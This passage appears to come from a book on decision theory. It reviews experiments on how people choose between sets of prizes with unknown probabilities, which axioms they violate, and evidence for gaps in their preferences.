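Vrijdags (2013), in *Min- and Max-induced rankings*, tested rules based on the best and worst outcomes in two experiments, with 101 and 131 participants, mostly students. Each question offered two sets of prizes in euros. The instructions described a set such as {28, 17} as a container of 100 tickets, some marked 28 and the rest 17, in unknown proportions. Participants picked the container they would rather draw a ticket from, and answered every question twice. Vrijdags told them that ten randomly selected participants would draw from one of their chosen containers for real money.

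Rules that start from the worst outcome, rules that start from the best outcome, and a plain average of the prizes each give a different pattern of answers to three of the questions.

| Choice | Worst outcome first | Best outcome first | Average | Estimated share preferring the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 5} or {7, 1} | First set | Second set | First set | 3% |
| {25, 20} or {21} | Second set | First set | First set | 5% |
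| {29, 3} or {28, 27, 2} | First set | First set | Second set | 87% |

Vrijdags estimates that 82 per cent of participants followed the average in all three choices, 4 per cent followed the worst outcomes, and 2 per cent followed the best.

In the third choice, most participants chose {28, 27, 2} over {29, 3}. This also counts against the Hurwicz rule, though Vrijdags did not set out to test it. {29, 3} has a better best outcome and a better worst outcome, so the Hurwicz rule ranks it higher whatever the weight. Even the cautious incomplete ranking, which leaves many sets unranked, places {29, 3} higher.

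These shares are estimates because people do not always give the same answer twice. In the third choice, 12 participants picked {29, 3} both times, 60 picked {28, 27, 2} both times, and 29 switched. Vrijdags used a model by Michael Birnbaum in which everyone has a true preference but reports the opposite with probability e, which can differ between questions. Under this model, a participant gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). With 29 of 101 people switching, e is about 0.18.

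### The axioms participants broke

Vrijdags also tested the axioms behind the rules. Most tests used a pair of choices, and participants broke the axiom if their two answers conflicted.

| Axiom | First choice | Second choice | Estimated share breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set dominance | {28, 17} or {28, 17, 13} | {37, 28, 17} or {28, 17} | 3% |
| Independence, adding a worst outcome | {20} or {20, 18} | {20, 1} or {20, 18, 1} | 98% |
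| Independence, adding a best outcome | {4, 3} or {3} | {35, 4, 3} or {35, 3} | 52% |
| Independence, for sets with no shared outcome | {100} or {95, 90} | {100, 10} or {95, 90, 10} | 94% |
| Neutrality | {15, 10} or {11} | {25, 15} or {24} | 92% |

Participants nearly always respected set dominance. They also preferred a set when any one of its prizes was raised. For example, all 101 people in the first experiment chose {20, 2} over {20, 1} both times. But they also cared about the distances between prizes, which violates neutrality, and about outcomes between the best and worst.

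Participants had to pick one set and could not report a tie. This matters because ordinary independence allows two sets to tie after both gain a new outcome. A tie cannot explain the 98 per cent result. If people were indifferent between {20, 1} and {20, 18, 1} and picked at random, about a quarter would choose {20, 18, 1} twice, but 94 of 101 did. The 52 per cent result is weaker evidence. Between {35, 4, 3} and {35, 3}, 31 people chose the first set twice, 35 chose the second twice and 35 switched, which is much closer to the result of random picking.

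The percentages do not show how often people would break these axioms in everyday choices, because Vrijdags designed most of the questions to provoke violations, and the paper's main tables include only the test of each axiom that produced the most violations. In one of the milder cases in the full data, 89 of 101 people chose {67, 49, 45} over {70, 50, 2} both times, and 74 still chose the first set both times after 5 and 1 were added to both sets. The prizes were also small gains, and people may pay more attention to the worst outcome when it is a serious loss.

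### Equal weights do not fit either

The average predicted the three choices in the first table well, but it fails to predict some others. Vrijdags estimates that 89 per cent of participants preferred {40, 15} to a certain 20 and also preferred {40, 20, 15} to {40, 15}. No utility function with equal weights can produce both preferences, because if {40, 15} has a higher average utility than 20, adding 20 to the set must lower its average.

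Vrijdags and Marchant (2015), in *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility*, tested equal weighting directly with 193 participants, using the same task and kind of payment. Under any averaging rule, the union of two sets with no shared outcomes ranks between the two sets, or level with both if they tie. In four tests, between 46 and 81.5 per cent of participants violated this condition. When participants compared {30, 23}, {27, 25} and their union {30, 27, 25, 23} in pairs, an estimated 73 per cent preferred the union to each of the smaller sets.

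Participants came closer to satisfying a form of independence that applies only to sets of equal size. In one test, they chose between {40, 1} and {11, 10}, then chose again with 37, 25 and 22 added to both sets. About a third switched to the other option. Across four such tests, 19 to 35 per cent of participants violated the axiom, although different people violated it in different tests. Vrijdags and Marchant estimate that between 10 and 50 per cent of participants satisfied it in all four.

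One proposed model gives each outcome a weight that depends on its rank within the set and on the size of the set. Suppose each outcome gets three times the weight of the next-highest outcome. The set {94, 25} is then worth 76.75, {45, 43, 32} about 43.5, and their union about 77.2. These values match the most common pattern in one test, where an estimated 66 per cent of participants preferred {94, 25} to {45, 43, 32} and preferred the union to both.

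Vrijdags and Marchant chose that weighting after seeing the results, so its match with them is weak evidence for it. With utility equal to money, the same weighting makes {50, 17} worth about 41.8, yet about three-quarters of the participants in Vrijdags's second experiment preferred a certain 30 to that set. A curved utility function or different weights for different people might explain both results, but a model that flexible needs testing on new choices.

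### Telling gaps from ties and mistakes

Participants in experiments like these have to pick one of two sets even if they do not rank them. Birnbaum's model does not allow for unranked pairs, so it treats each pick as a true preference, possibly misreported. When a question is repeated, people who pick at random between unranked sets will often change their answer, but so will people who are indifferent or who find the choice hard and make mistakes. A changed answer therefore does not show which of these explanations is right.

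Experimenters can run the sweetening test by adding a small bonus to one option, but it is hard to distinguish a gap from a weak preference reported with errors. Vrijdags's data illustrate the difficulty, although she did not design the questions for this purpose. When the alternative to a certain 27 euros changed from {35, 19} to {40, 19}, the estimated share preferring the gamble rose from 37 to 51 per cent, but the number of people who switched between their two answers hardly changed, from 34 to 31 of 131. Some people may have had gaps that five euros did not close. Or the improvement may have settled the choice for some people and made it difficult for others who had previously preferred the 27 euros. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to offer the same people a series of small improvements.

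Such a series can vary the chance of a prize instead of a sum of money. Like the investor who could not rank £50 against any chance of £100 between 55 and 65 per cent, a participant may report no preference across a range of chances. They may have a gap in their preferences or may not notice small differences in probability, but they cannot be indifferent across the whole range.

Experimenters can also let participants postpone a choice or delegate it, sometimes for a small fee. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option would do. Someone who neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good might pay in the hope of forming a preference. But people might also pay because they have a settled preference they have not yet worked out, or because they want to avoid blame. Someone who will never form a preference may see no point in waiting, so a refusal to postpone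 does not prove that preferences are complete.

Paying to randomise is also evidence against indifference, but people with complete preferences can have a reason to do it. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win a prize if you guess the colour of the ball drawn. Tossing a fair coin to choose your guess gives you a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Someone who judges each option by its lowest possible chance of winning would pay for the coin toss, even though they can rank all the options.

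#### Two experiments on incomplete preferences

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, distinguish incomplete preferences from this liking for randomisation. In their first experiment, about half the participants made choices that are inconsistent with having complete preferences that satisfy an axiom called certainty independence. Under this axiom, mixing two gambles with the same certain prize, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare. These choices alone do not show which assumption fails, and the person who pays for the coin toss in the urn example could have complete preferences.

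Cettolin and Riedl's second experiment used a task for which models that keep completeness but drop the axiom make different predictions from models of incomplete preferences. They report that the choices of about half the participants fitted a model in which someone prefers one gamble to another only if it does well enough under every probability distribution they consider. They conclude that mistakes, distorted views of probability and indifference that does not carry over from one comparison to the next cannot explain the pattern. The result held when they varied the prize in the gamble with unknown chances. This is stronger evidence of gaps in preferences than switching between repeated answers, because the main alternatives do not predict the pattern, but it still depends on having considered the right alternatives.

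In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti let participants report directly that their preferences are incomplete. Participants rank lotteries, and the researchers use the rankings to estimate their preferences. The researchers then use the estimate to predict what each participant would choose in questions the participant never faces, and pay them based on those predictions. An invented ranking could distort the estimate and lead to a worse payment, so participants have a reason to report only rankings they actually have.

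About 40 per cent of participants expressed incomplete preferences, but infrequently. They were about equally likely to do so when their beliefs were precise, when their beliefs were imprecise, and when the probabilities were known. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that the gaps in preferences come more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. Both experiments find signs of gaps in a large minority or about half of participants, but a person with a gap may still rank most pairs of options.

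### Contradictions in a portfolio task

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in people's preferences by studying their ordinary choices, without asking them about the gaps. They reanalyse an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014) in which 154 participants each made 50 investment decisions. Each time, participants divided a budget between three securities, each of which paid out in a different one of three states. The second state had a known probability of one third, while the first and third had unknown probabilities adding up to two thirds. Prices changed at random from round to round, and at the end the experimenters paid participants for one randomly selected round.

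The method depends on what people could have bought but did not. Suppose a participant makes the following two choices and, for simplicity, buys nothing that pays in the second state. The pair (40, 20) means 40 tokens if the first state occurs and 20 if the third does.

| Round | Price per token, first and third states | Budget | Portfolio chosen | Cost of the other portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
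| 1 | 1 and 1 | 60 | (40, 20) | 55 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 90 | (20, 35) | 80 |

In each round, the participant could have bought the other portfolio and had money left over for extra tokens, with the spare money acting as a sweetening. Someone who regarded the portfolios as equally good should have bought the cheaper one and spent the difference on more tokens, so indifference cannot explain the choices. No complete preference that favors more money over less can explain both choices either, if the participant always follows it accurately.

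Dembo and colleagues therefore treat such contradictory pairs as failures of completeness, and longer cycles that contain no contradictory pair as failures of transitivity. Two securities are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of failure, which is one reason for using three.

Only 20 of the 154 participants made fully consistent choices. The other 134 each had at least one contradictory pair, and 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no contradictory pair. The median participant had 4 contradictory pairs out of 1,225 pairs of rounds. To measure how serious the contradictions are, Dembo and colleagues find the smallest percentage cut, applied equally to all of a participant's budgets, that would remove them. In the example, a cut of just over 8 per cent is enough, because the participant could then no longer have afforded (20, 35) in round 1. The median cut was only 3.6 per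 cent, but for a tenth of participants it was more than 13 per cent.

These small departures could come from gaps or from noise. Someone with complete preferences may click on the wrong point of a three-dimensional graph, lose concentration or change their mind about risk during the 50 rounds. But someone with many gaps may never contradict themselves, like the investor who always settled hard choices by taking the safer option. The number of contradictory pairs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many gaps someone has.

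Dembo and colleagues also compare these participants with 168 others who did the same task knowing that each state had a probability of one third. This second group also had a median of 4 contradictory pairs, and needed a median cut of about 3 per cent. If the contradictions reflect gaps, unknown probabilities are not their main cause, which agrees with Nielsen and Rigotti's conclusion about tastes. But we would also expect similar rates of contradiction if both groups simply made mistakes.

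#### Caution about the unknown states

The same data show how people treat states with unknown probabilities. Dembo and colleagues test a model that gives a weight of one third to the state whose probability is known. The model splits the remaining two thirds between the lower and the higher of the other two payoffs, with a share α going to the lower one. In effect, it applies the Hurwicz rule to the two states with unknown probabilities. The best-fitting values of α cluster just above one half, which indicates mild caution.

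This model fitted better for 43 per cent of participants, while the assumption that they treated the three states as equally likely fitted better for 45 per cent. The result does not conflict with Vrijdags's findings, because a task with only two unknown states has no middle outcome and so cannot test whether people would ignore one.

Dembo and colleagues test whether this caution is just noise by simulating participants who choose at random but are as consistent with equal probabilities as the real ones. Models that allow for unknown probabilities improve the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, so the real participants' departures from equal probabilities follow a pattern. A similar comparison could test whether people with complete preferences who make errors would produce the same contradictions.

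### What the evidence means for how people should choose

This evidence can improve predictions of what people will choose. For example, an assistant that recommended {29, 3} over {28, 27, 2} because its best and worst outcomes are higher would go against the preferences of most of Vrijdags's participants. The evidence can also weaken the claim that an axiom is obvious, since people should not violate an obvious axiom so easily.

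The experiment cannot show whether the participants were right to break the axiom. Those who preferred {20, 18, 1} to {20, 1} may have assumed that each amount was on about the same number of tickets. If so, they added information that the instructions had withheld, and their choice does not conflict with an axiom meant for complete ignorance. Otherwise, they may have overlooked the argument for the axiom, or understood and rejected it. An experimenter could explain the argument and ask them to choose again. If they changed their minds, that would suggest they had made a mistake by their own standards, but people can also be persuaded by a bad argument.

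A contradictory pair also does not show that someone chose irrationally, even if a gap in their preferences caused it. Suppose the participant in the portfolio example does not rank (40, 20) against (20, 35), even when either comes with a few extra tokens. Suppose also that a coin toss decides which round counts, so the participant gets (40, 20) if round 1 counts and (20, 35) if round 2 counts. If they had swapped the two purchases, they would have had the same chance of each portfolio, with extra tokens in both cases.

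This case has the same structure as Hare's two boxes, with the extra tokens in place of the $20, so prospectism requires the swap and Competitiveness permits the original choices. Participants in the real experiment did not know the later prices in advance, so they could not have planned the swap. Even if they could have, we could not learn which principle is correct by counting how many people fail to make it.
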